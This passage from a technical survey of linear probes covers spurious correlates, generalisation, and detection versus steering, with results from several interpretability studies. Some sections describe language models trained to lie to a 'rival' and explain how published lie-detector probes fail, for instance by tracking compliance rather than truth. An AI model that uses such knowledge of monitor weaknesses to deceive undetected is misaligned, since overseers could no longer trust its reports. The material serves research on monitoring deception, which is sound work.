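A probe can be highly selective even if it detects something that tends to accompany the concept rather than the concept itself, because random labels are unrelated to both. If horses in the training photographs always stand in pasture, a probe that detects pasture will be just as selective as one that detects horses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

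### Fitting noise in many dimensions

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' probes separated the training images perfectly, but this is no evidence that they learned the 148 concepts. The chosen layer outputs about 100,000 numbers for an image of standard size, so the probes could probably have fitted random labels just as well.

The probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy on 200 new test images per concept. A probe that had fitted only noise would score 50 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

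Shuffling the training labels directly tests whether a probe's accuracy comes from noise. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC fell to 0.488, about chance. They conclude that the probes trained on the true labels detect correctness and not spurious structure, but the test rules out only noise, for the reason given above.

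*What are They Thinking?* (2026) adds a test that limits the probe instead of changing the labels. It uses PCA to compress the activations to fewer dimensions, so the probe has fewer weights. If accuracy hardly changes, the probe's success does not depend on having many weights. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because PCA may have discarded a concept that accounts for little of the variation in the activations.

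### Reading a correlate of the label

A correlate is a feature that helps to predict the label but isn't part of the concept, such as pasture when the concept is horses. An ordinary test set cannot show whether a probe relies on a correlate, because the correlation is the same there as in the training data.

Suppose that one coordinate of the activation responds to the horse and another to the pasture, and that in training every photograph with a horse has pasture while no other photograph does. Both coordinates are then higher by 2 on average when a horse is present, so Δμ = (2, 2). Let the horse coordinate have a within-class variance of 4 and the pasture coordinate a variance of 1, with no correlation between them within a class. The discriminant direction Σ⁻¹Δμ is (0.5, 2), or (1, 4) after rescaling. With normally distributed noise, the AUROC values are:

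| Where the test photographs have pasture | Discriminant, (1, 4) | Mean difference, (1, 1) | Horse coordinate only, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with horses, as in training | 0.943 | 0.897 | 0.760 |
| In every photograph | 0.624 | 0.736 | 0.760 |
| Only without horses | 0.171 | 0.500 | 0.760 |

The discriminant gives pasture four times as much weight as the horse because pasture is the cleaner signal. As a result, the discriminant looks much better on familiar data than the direction that uses only the horse. When the correlation between horses and pasture reverses, the discriminant ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

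### Concept alignment in an image network

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how far real probes depend on correlates of the concept. For each concept, they ran the ordinary logistic probe on further images that did not contain the object and collected 50 that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second, deliberately misaligned probe to tell these false positives from the original negative examples. Although this probe was trained without any images of the object, it classified 74 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probe. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, whereas the directions for sinks and toilets, which tend to share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44.

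The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. However, the experiment's design produces some of the similarity between the ordinary probe and a new probe trained on its false positives. The ordinary probe selects these examples, so they score highly along its direction whatever that direction represents, and the new probe will tend to point the same way. The researchers' measures of concept alignment, meaning how well a direction captures the intended concept, do not depend on this selection.

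Hard accuracy is a probe's accuracy on test images in which the researchers replaced the background with a random scene that lacks the object. A probe that relies on the object's usual surroundings should do badly on these images.

The segmentation score measures where in the image a probe's evidence comes from. The network's layer keeps a grid of positions, and the probe's score is the sum of the contributions from each position. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that comes from inside the object's outline.

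Augmentation robustness measures how much an irrelevant change to the image, such as flipping it or replacing its background, moves the activation along the probe direction w. If w has length one and the activation changes by Δh, the robustness is one minus the average of |w·Δh| / ‖Δh‖. Nearly any direction scores high. A random direction in 100,000 dimensions would score above 0.99, so only differences between methods are informative.

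They compared the logistic probe with the mean difference and with a segmentation probe, which they trained so that its contributions matched the object's outline. They also tried pooled versions, which use the same weights at every grid position.

| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
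| Mean difference | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation probe | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Logistic probe, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Mean difference, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation probe, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

The logistic probe's accuracy fell almost to chance when the backgrounds were changed. Part of the drop may be because the pasted images look unlike anything in the training data. But the segmentation probe lost far less accuracy, and it led on hard accuracy even though it had by far the lowest ordinary accuracy. Someone choosing a method by ordinary accuracy would therefore have chosen the wrong one for objects in unusual places. Pooling improved both kinds of accuracy for every method in the table.

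The mean difference also did not improve with more training images, while the logistic probe kept improving. If 99 of 100 horses stand in a pasture, the one exception hardly changes the mean, but a logistic probe can give it a large weight. The mean differences for different concepts were also more similar to each other than the logistic probes were, with an average cosine similarity of 0.206 compared with 0.086.

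Visualizations of the probes' responses support these numbers. The images that best matched the logistic direction for "car" were street scenes with roads, vegetation and buildings. For "building", many probes relied on the upper corners of the image, probably to detect sky.

The probes still captured something of their concepts. A tiny step along the "dog" direction raised the network's outputs for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for most other classes. In several late layers, the dog breeds did not stand out this way. The researchers attribute this to poor alignment rather than poor separability, and advise against choosing a layer by accuracy alone.

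### When two labels coincide

A few training images of horses on beaches would be enough for a classifier to distinguish horses from pasture. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a case in which the training data contain no such exceptions. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model's task is to report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. In ally conversations, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Training a truth probe on these conversations is therefore the same computation as training a probe for the prescribed answer and produces the same weights, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

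In rival conversations, the truth label is always the opposite of the prescribed-answer label, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the truth has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer. A truth probe that scores well below chance on these conversations therefore detects the prescribed answer equally far above chance.

The main experiment used Google's Gemma-2-9B, which Jayabahu trained by reinforcement learning until it lied in every rival conversation tested. Each prompt assigned random letters to the two values so that a probe could not succeed by reading the letter the model was about to produce. At the final layer, probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score is not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

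Four other reward-trained models that lied to rivals almost every time showed the same contrast. Their ally-trained probes scored 0.000 to 0.056, while probes trained on mixed data scored 1.000. In two further models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. So when the labels coincide in training, a probe may or may not follow the prescribed answer, and the ally data cannot determine which.

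The mixed probes had labelled lies and about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers of examples. The result therefore shows that the true bit remained readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. When the model instead had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a mixed probe on a Gemma model instructed to lie stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4.

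Retraining a probe for each condition adds another ambiguity. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded system prompts and trained a new ally probe for each. In rival conversations, the new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while those of a fixed probe, trained once on a reference prompt, ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, the new and fixed probes both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations the new probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the fixed probe's was 0.986.

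### Lie detectors and role-play

Probes published as lie detectors have similar weaknesses. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier designs, all linear probes that differ mainly in their training data, on 8,916 responses from three language models. The models answered yes/no questions both as the usual assistant and as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

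Only the personas answer falsely, so when each answer follows the prompt that produced it, the prompt reveals the label. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the persona's prompt. In each of three more data sets, truth conflicts with a possible correlate. In the compliance set, the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction that the correct answer breaks. The table gives AUROCs for five of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

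| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona's prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
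| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The four older probes in the table look equally good in the first column. Two of them fall below chance when the prompt no longer reveals the label, and all four fall below chance when truth and compliance conflict. They evidently rely on the fact that a false answer usually breaks an instruction.

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression. It differs in its training data, which include questions where the system prompt orders a wrong answer and the correct answer is still labeled true. Its perfect compliance score is unsurprising, because the researchers built the data to separate truth from compliance. Its score of 0.976 on personas is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. There are probably more correlates to find. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three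 conflict tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

These scores also depend on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even when it fits the persona. A probe that tracked the persona's beliefs would fail by this standard.

### Medical questions in other styles and from other exams

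Probes that do well on familiar data can generalise unevenly to new data, as *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) notes. A change of data set usually alters style, topic and difficulty together, so a drop in performance is hard to explain. To separate some of these changes, Mishra and colleagues took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's own words, clinical notes and casual internet language. They trained logistic probes on the textbook versions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on questions left out of training.

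The average AUROC on new textbook questions was 0.775. The table shows how much it fell under each change.

| Change from training to testing | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Different medical specialties, same exam and style | 0.031 |
| Other three registers, same questions | 0.095 |
| MMLU-medical, another set of exam questions | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, Indian medical entrance exams | 0.21 |

Before these changes, the probes scored 0.275 above the chance level of 0.5. Changing the register removed about a third of that advantage, and moving to MedMCQA removed about three quarters. The register gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 under three rules for choosing the layer. Training on all four registers recovered 0.061 on average in the three non-textbook registers, so part of the gap came from a lack of varied training examples.

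Question format does not explain the failure on MedMCQA. The researchers had 100 of its questions rewritten in MedQA's format with the same answers, and the AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the originals. A probe trained on MedMCQA also transferred poorly to MedQA, scoring 0.607. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how the exam's writers construct wrong answers, but they did not test this directly. On 84 questions written by members of the public, the probes scored 0.695 and 0.680 in the two larger models and 0.542 and 0.606 in the two smaller ones.

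### Readable information and used information

Even a probe that detects the right concept on all data would not show that the network uses it. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations. Elazar and colleagues found that removing a property that probes predict well does not always harm a model's performance much.

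More recent work shows the same gap inside language models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which components of a model contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's output. Disabling the components that contribute only to the probe's score made the score collapse but left the model's behaviour almost unchanged. In the Gemma model that lied to every rival, Jayabahu added the direction of the perfect mixed probe to the activations, at strengths up to 1.35 times the activations' typical length. At most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

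### When a correlate is good enough

A probe that detects only a correlate of a concept can still be useful for some purposes. Someone searching for horses in a photo library can use a pasture detector if the horses there nearly always stand in fields. Similarly, a monitoring probe needs to rank cases correctly on the inputs it will be used on, and a correlate is enough if it stays correlated with the concept on those inputs. Mishra and colleagues accordingly regard their probes as usable for monitoring within one data set, but not on another without retraining.

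AUROC, however, does not measure everything a monitor needs. In one of the medical models, the best cut-off for the probe's probability ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the register, so a fixed alarm threshold would have failed even where the probe still ranked answers well. A monitor should also outperform simpler methods, but in the two larger models, the probe did about as well as the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

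Relying on a correlate of a concept is hardest to justify when the monitored model can change or act under instructions that the probe's training data did not cover. A lie detector that detects non-compliance may work while lying breaks the rules, but it will fail when someone instructs the model to lie. Testing it on more conversations similar to its training data would not reveal this failure, so its evaluation needs cases where truth and compliance conflict.

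Explaining a network requires more than monitoring it does. If a "horse" direction also contains pasture, finding that the network is sensitive to that direction doesn't show whether it is sensitive to horses or to pasture. But the breadth of the mean difference may be an advantage for reducing a network's reliance on an unwanted feature. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest it for this purpose because it captures everything that correlates with the feature.

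## Why linear classifiers are the baseline, and what benchmarks find

Researchers use linear probes as the baseline for other detection methods, although there are limits to what a probe's accuracy shows. Two large benchmarks have also compared probe directions with other directions for steering a model's output. Relative to the alternatives, probes perform much less well at steering than at detection.

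### The case for a cheap standard

Fitting a linear probe takes very little time once the activations are stored. When Zaigrajew and colleagues timed their methods on photographs of birds, using 768-dimensional activations, a linear SVM took between 0.5 and 1.2 seconds per concept.

The training problem is also convex, which means that if no small change to the weights lowers the loss, no large change does either. With an L2 penalty, exactly one weight vector is best, so two people who use the same data and penalty should get the same direction. Unlike a neural network, a probe can't do badly because of an unlucky starting point.

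Finally, a probe trains directly on the labels that define the task. A method that needs more resources than a probe and detects concepts less well is therefore not worth using as a detector. It may still be useful for other purposes, such as steering or finding concepts that nobody has labelled.

The gap in performance between a linear probe and a nonlinear one estimates what the linear probe misses. Suppose a concept is present whenever two coordinates of the activation have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. Each coordinate then has the same distribution with and without the concept, and a linear probe does no better than guessing, while a nonlinear probe can separate the classes perfectly. If the gap is near zero, a linear probe loses little compared with the nonlinear probes tried so far, though a more flexible probe, or one with more training data,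 might still find something it misses.

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, compared a linear probe baseline with a more elaborate method for detecting whether a sentence from a company report or news article concerns environmental, social or governance matters. They had 2,000 sentences for each topic, labelled by human experts. The more elaborate method, the recursive feature machine (RFM), trains a nonlinear predictor on the activations and extracts the directions to which its output is most sensitive. The linear probe used a ridge classifier, which is linear and fitted by penalised least squares, at nearly every layer, and combined the layers' scores with a logistic regression. The table gives each method's best accuracy, in per cent, over the models they tried.

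| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95.1 | 92.2 | 86.4 |
| RFM directions | 94.0 | 86.8 | 84.6 |
| Asking the model "yes or no" | 93.0 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Logistic regression on a text-embedding model | 94.3 | 92.5 | 83.6 |
| Logistic regression on word and phrase counts | 88.3 | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| Language model fine-tuned for the topic | 95.7 | 93.4 | 89.7 |

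The linear probe was more accurate than the RFM directions for every model and topic, and came within 0.6 to 3.3 points of classifiers that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for the task. For governance, though, a simpler baseline that used weighted counts of words and word pairs did nearly as well as the probe, so most of what the probe detects there is available from the words themselves.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

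When two methods are compared, they should have the same labels and the same number of examples. For their main figures, Hazenoot and colleagues trained each probe on 1,600 sentences and each RFM on 1,000. They therefore refitted the probes on the same 1,000 sentences and report that the probes still outperformed the RFMs. Equal labels matter even more when one method normally works without any. If a probe trains on labelled examples while the other method relies on an automatic description of a feature, the comparison measures the value of the labels as well as the quality of the directions.

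The methods also have to use the same layer, or the researchers have to choose each method's layer by the same rule on validation data. A concept may be easier to detect at some layers than at others, so a method whose layer is chosen from thirty has an advantage over one with a fixed layer. Picking the best layer on the test set inflates the result.

The methods should also combine a language model's token activations in the same way. The usual options for this step, called pooling, are to keep only the last token's activation, average them all, or take the largest value of each coordinate. Hazenoot and colleagues picked the best of the three for each probe but used only the last token's activation for RFM. The wording around each sentence matters too, because the model processes it along with the sentence. The two methods often had different wording in their main comparison. When both used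 the same wording for governance, the probe beat the leading RFM direction in 20 of 21 combinations of model and wording.

Tuning alone can determine which method does best in a comparison, as Gao and colleagues found with the penalty of a logistic probe. So Zaigrajew and colleagues tried 20 penalty strengths for each probe, from 0.001 to 1,000, and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation data. The mean difference has no penalty to tune. For steering, every method needs a strength α, and each should get the same number of attempts to find a good value.

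### The same concepts, detected and steered

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested directions for both detection and steering on the same concepts. They used two models from Google's open Gemma-2 family, testing layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model. For each of these four layers, they took 500 concepts and trained on 144 example texts per concept, which a language model had written.

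The detection test included hard negatives, texts that resemble examples of the concept but don't contain it. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might be a passage that uses "bank" in the financial sense. A direction that responds to a word regardless of its meaning scores worse on these texts.

The steering test used general instructions with no connection to the concept. The researchers steered the model while it wrote its answer, and another language model graded the result from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether the concept appears, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades,

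3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

where c, i and f are the grades for concept, instruction and fluency. It counts as zero if any grade is zero. A text with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one full of the concept that ignores the instruction scores nothing. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on some instructions and measured the score on others.

Wu and colleagues compared the probe and the mean difference with directions from two other sources, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and ReFT-r1, a method they introduced. An SAE is a network trained without labels to reconstruct activations. Its encoder turns an activation into many feature values, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of vectors, one per feature. Any of these decoder vectors can serve as a steering direction. ReFT-r1 learns one direction per concept for both detection and steering. During training,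 it adds the direction to the model's activations and adjusts it to improve the model's predictions of text that contains the concept.

The table shows averages over the four sites. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the model's weights.

| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering score, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
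| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its automatic description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

The mean difference, the probe and ReFT-r1 score within 0.004 of each other in detection. In steering, the mean difference scores more than twice as high as the probe, and ReFT-r1 more than five times as high. The mean difference beats the probe at all four sites, scoring 0.297 to the probe's 0.095 at the earlier layer of the small model and 0.158 to 0.099 at the later layer of the large one.

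These steering scores are low in absolute terms. The harmonic mean of the three grades is between 1 and 2 unless a grade is zero, in which case it is zero. An average of 0.098 therefore means that only about 5 to 10 per cent of the texts steered with the probe direction scored above zero, compared with 12 to 24 per cent for the mean difference and 27 to 54 per cent for ReFT-r1. The overall score does not distinguish failed texts that lacked the concept from those that steering made incoherent.

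ReFT-r1's advantage in steering agrees with the much smaller sentiment experiment by Tigges and colleagues, where a direction trained for its effect on the output also beat the probe direction. In both cases, the better method was trained on what the model does after its activations are changed along the direction, which a probe's logistic loss does not measure.

The two SAE rows show how much labels matter for detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature with the best AUROC, instead of choosing one by its description, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The steering score did not improve, so choosing a feature that detects the concept well did not help find one that produces it.

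*AxBench* is unclear about how the detection test combines token scores into one score per text, describing the step as taking the maximum in one place and the average in another. This makes the AUROC values harder to reproduce exactly, but the contrast between detection and steering is far too large to result from how the scores were combined.

### A partial rebuttal for sparse autoencoders

The SAE steering result depends on which features researchers use and what they believe those features mean. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the features themselves steer well and that the problem was their automatic descriptions. They treat an SAE as a collection of linear probes with unknown labels and try to label them using data.

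They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag each post with its topics. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted a tag if that share exceeded a threshold. They scored the predictions with a measure that combines precision (the share of predicted posts that have the tag) and recall (the share of tagged posts that were predicted to have it). They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, screened out features with little apparent influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

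To steer, they fixed the chosen feature at a value α and let the decoder rebuild the activation. An SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly, so they added the original reconstruction error back in. Everything except the chosen feature then cancels, and the new activation is

h + (α − z)d,

where z is the feature's ordinary value and d is its decoder vector. This is the usual steering operation with a strength that varies from token to token.

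With the new labels, steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* and about matched it on several forums, but stayed below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their procedure on layer 32 and held out layer 17 to test whether it would carry over to an earlier layer. They also steered with 100 random features under the original descriptions, and these scored about as low as Wu and colleagues had found. The improvement therefore comes mostly from the selection and labelling of features, not from other differences in the set-up.

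However, the two studies set the SAE different tasks. Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts and required every method to produce each of them. Jørgensen and Hansen searched through many features and tags and kept the best matches, which excluded concepts for which the SAE has no good feature. The remaining concepts may also be easier, since a tag like "baseball" is simpler than many automatic descriptions. Prompting also improved when the researchers switched to the tags, which supports this explanation. But easier concepts don't fully explain the result, because the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed on the grade for the concept alone.

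Jørgensen and Hansen showed that some SAE features are good steering directions and that researchers can find them using labelled data. Features selected without the screen for influence on the output steered nearly as well, which suggests that detection and control may be more closely connected for SAE features than the earlier result implied. But Jørgensen and Hansen did not steer with probe directions or the mean difference, so the contrast between those two still stands. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, where it can help test whether a feature's label is right.

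### Probes trained on sparse autoencoder features

A probe can also take SAE features as inputs. If these features match concepts more closely than the raw coordinates do, a classifier that combines a few of them might need less data or rely less on correlates of the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* under conditions that ought to favour SAE features: few training examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

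Probes on SAE features performed best on some data sets, but a researcher does not know in advance which ones. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to the candidate methods helps when the best candidate is chosen on validation data. They found no consistent gain over choosing among ordinary methods alone. They also found that simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results in other proposed uses, such as spotting spurious correlations in a data set.

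A probe on raw activations is the baseline for a probe on SAE features because the two have the same labels and the same task, and differ only in the SAE step, which takes a lot of compute. The SAE discards some of the information in the activations, which a probe on the raw activations can still use.

### Removing concepts from image models

With language models, it is hard to separate the quality of a direction from the effects of choosing layers, tokens, steering strength and the model that grades the text. Zaigrajew and colleagues built their benchmark on image models to avoid these choices. They used three pretrained models (DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP) that each turn an image into one final vector, and trained a small classifier on these vectors for a task. They then removed a concept from the vectors by projection, which doesn't require choosing a steering strength, and ran the classifier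 on the edited vectors. For most concepts, they fitted each direction to 500 images with the concept and 500 without.

They compared 16 ways of finding a direction, but three of them, including the mean difference, turned out to be the same. One of the other two divides the covariance between activation and label by the variance of the label, which equals the mean difference when the label is yes/no.

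Apart from AUROC, the benchmark has four measures that need defining:

- Maximum similarity is the highest cosine similarity between a concept's direction and the direction of any other concept in the data set. Low values mean that the method gives different concepts different directions.
- Cross-concept robustness is the share of a direction's AUROC that survives the removal of another concept, for whichever removal does the most harm. A direction with an AUROC of 0.83 and a robustness of 0.82 falls to 0.68 in that worst case.
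- Collateral damage is the loss in the classifier's accuracy, in percentage points, on images that never contained the removed concept. Ideally it is zero. It is a measure of side effects.
- Steering disparity applies when the researchers have added the concept to a clean image themselves. It is the share of the lost accuracy that is still missing after removal. Zero means full recovery, 1 means that removal did nothing, and values above 1 mean that it made matters worse.

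CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, such as smiling or bald. The classifier's task was to predict whether the person is male, and the other 39 attributes were the concepts to detect and remove. The table shows averages over these concepts for DINOv2. AurA weights each coordinate by how well it detects the concept on its own, and ignores coordinates with an AUROC of 0.5 or less.

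| Direction | AUROC | Maximum similarity | Cross-concept robustness | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression on SAE features | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Mean difference | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| AurA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| AurA on SAE features | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
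| Leading principal component | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 8.26 |

Two nonlinear probes, an SVM with a curved boundary and a transformer pretrained on tabular data, also reached 0.88, so using a linear probe does not seem to hurt performance on CelebA. The same holds on ISIC, a set of skin-lesion images, where all four probes reached 0.91.

The mean difference is only slightly worse at detection, but deleting it does far more collateral damage. Its maximum similarity of 0.82 suggests why. Many of the attributes are more common in one sex, so the average face with such an attribute differs partly in sex from the average face without it. Deleting the mean difference therefore removes some of the information the classifier needs. A probe can give less weight to these shared differences if they don't help separate the examples. The choice of task probably exaggerates the effect, since sex is correlated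 with so many of the other labels.

How well a method detects a concept does not determine how much damage it does. AurA has the same AUROC and maximum similarity as the mean difference, but does about one twenty-fifth of the damage.

Low collateral damage does not prove that a removal worked, because a removal that changes nothing the classifier uses would have zero collateral damage. AurA on SAE features has the lowest damage in the table, but its directions for different concepts are almost identical, so they can hardly be specific to each concept. CelebA has no paired photographs of the same face with and without an attribute, so researchers cannot use it to check whether the classifier behaves as if the attribute were gone.

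The advantage of the probes in collateral damage also depends on the data:

| Image model and data | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CelebA | 0.20 | 1.23 | 17.6 |
| SigLIP, CelebA | 0.32 | 1.27 | 11.3 |
| DINOv2, ISIC | 1.55 | 2.30 | 9.02 |
| CLIP, ISIC | 4.14 | 4.65 | 4.36 |
| SigLIP, ISIC | 1.67 | 1.76 | 7.70 |
| CLIP, Waterbirds, land background | 5.63 | 5.21 | 3.38 |
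| SigLIP, Waterbirds, land background | 11.6 | 11.6 | 6.73 |

The ISIC figures are averages over only four concepts, and their margins of error are often as large as the figures. On Waterbirds, where the task is to tell land birds from water birds and the concept is the background, the order reverses for CLIP and SigLIP. Zaigrajew and colleagues consider this data set low-quality because its two concepts, land and water, are almost exact opposites, and they report it only in an appendix. The reversal is still a reason not to treat low side effects as a fixed property of probe directions.

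SAE-based methods had mixed results on this benchmark. Logistic regression on SAE features, with its weights decoded back into a direction in the original space, had a lower AUROC than ordinary logistic regression on both CelebA and ISIC for all three image models. Methods that first filter the SAE's features did better on side effects. One of them, which keeps only 16 features, had lower collateral damage than the SVM on CelebA, at 0.00 with CLIP and 0.03 with SigLIP. Its AUROC was also lower, at 0.80 and 0.84 compared with the SVM's 0.90 and 0.91.

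### Restoring predictions after a watermark

Zaigrajew and colleagues printed a transparent word across photographs to get each picture with and without the concept, so that they could measure whether a removal succeeds. They had trained the classifiers on pictures labeled with the name of the class shown, which made the classifiers rely on the text. Adding the word "husky" to pictures of cats lowered accuracy by 42 points for CLIP's classifier and 16 for SigLIP's. Adding "church" to pictures of goldfish lowered it by 24 and 12 points. The accuracy of DINOv2's classifier did not drop in either case, and DINOv2 does not learn from captions.

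The next table gives the steering disparity after removal, for directions fitted to pairs of pictures from all ten classes. The last column is for LAT, which is based on differences within pairs.

| Image model and watermark | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | Mean difference | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, "husky" on cats | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| SigLIP, "husky" on cats | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
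| CLIP, "church" on goldfish | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| SigLIP, "church" on goldfish | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Here the mean difference restores more of the lost accuracy than either probe in all four cases. Of the 42 points of accuracy lost on CLIP's cats, 35 are still missing after removing the SVM direction and 17 after removing the mean difference. All three directions detect the watermark almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.98. LAT is much the weakest detector, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86, but it restores the most accuracy.

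Each class has only 50 test pictures, so some of these gaps represent very few pictures. A loss of 16 points is eight pictures, and the difference between 0.39 and 0.11 for SigLIP's cats is about two pictures. The gap for CLIP's cats is about nine pictures, which is firmer evidence.

The ranking also depends on the training pictures. When the researchers fitted the directions only to pictures of the class with the watermark, logistic regression did better than the mean difference in two of the four cases, and it fully restored the accuracy for CLIP's goldfish. The mean difference did at least as well as the SVM in every training set-up. LAT depends on matched pairs. When the watermarked and clean pictures were different photographs, its disparity rose to between 1.3 and 3.6, which means removal did more harm than the watermark.

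On CelebA, the probe directions detect better than the mean difference and have fewer side effects. On watermarks, they detect at least as well but usually restore less. These results are compatible because side effects concern images without the concept, while disparity concerns images with it. A direction can avoid harming images without the concept and still fail to repair those with it. Part of the explanation is that a probe's weighting of noise affects detection differently from steering.

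Corrupted pictures are the extreme case of a concept that is easy to detect but hard to remove. Zaigrajew and colleagues added random noise or blur to photographs and tried to remove the corruption as if it were a concept. With CLIP, every direction except LAT detected both corruptions with an AUROC that rounded to 1.0. The best removal of noise, along a principal component, recovered only 30 per cent of the lost accuracy, and every removal of blur lowered accuracy further. Deleting a direction cannot restore the detail that blur destroys.

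A method's rank in detection therefore does not determine its rank in control. Zaigrajew and colleagues likewise conclude that AUROC is a poor proxy for side effects and for successful removal. Choosing a direction for steering or removal requires comparing how candidates affect the output, both on inputs that have the concept and on inputs that lack it.

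## Why the best direction for reading can be the wrong one to push along

In *AxBench*, the probe direction and the mean difference detected concepts about equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high in steering. This is partly because a classifier's weights describe how to extract a signal from data, which can differ from how the signal appears in the data. Neuroscientists worked out this distinction for classifiers trained on brain recordings, and it also applies to probes trained on activations.

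### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two vectors for any signal in a recording, a filter and a pattern. The filter is a set of weights whose dot product with the recording estimates the signal. The pattern gives the strength and sign with which the signal appears in each measurement channel, such as a scalp electrode. A linear probe is a filter, and the coordinates of an activation correspond to the channels.

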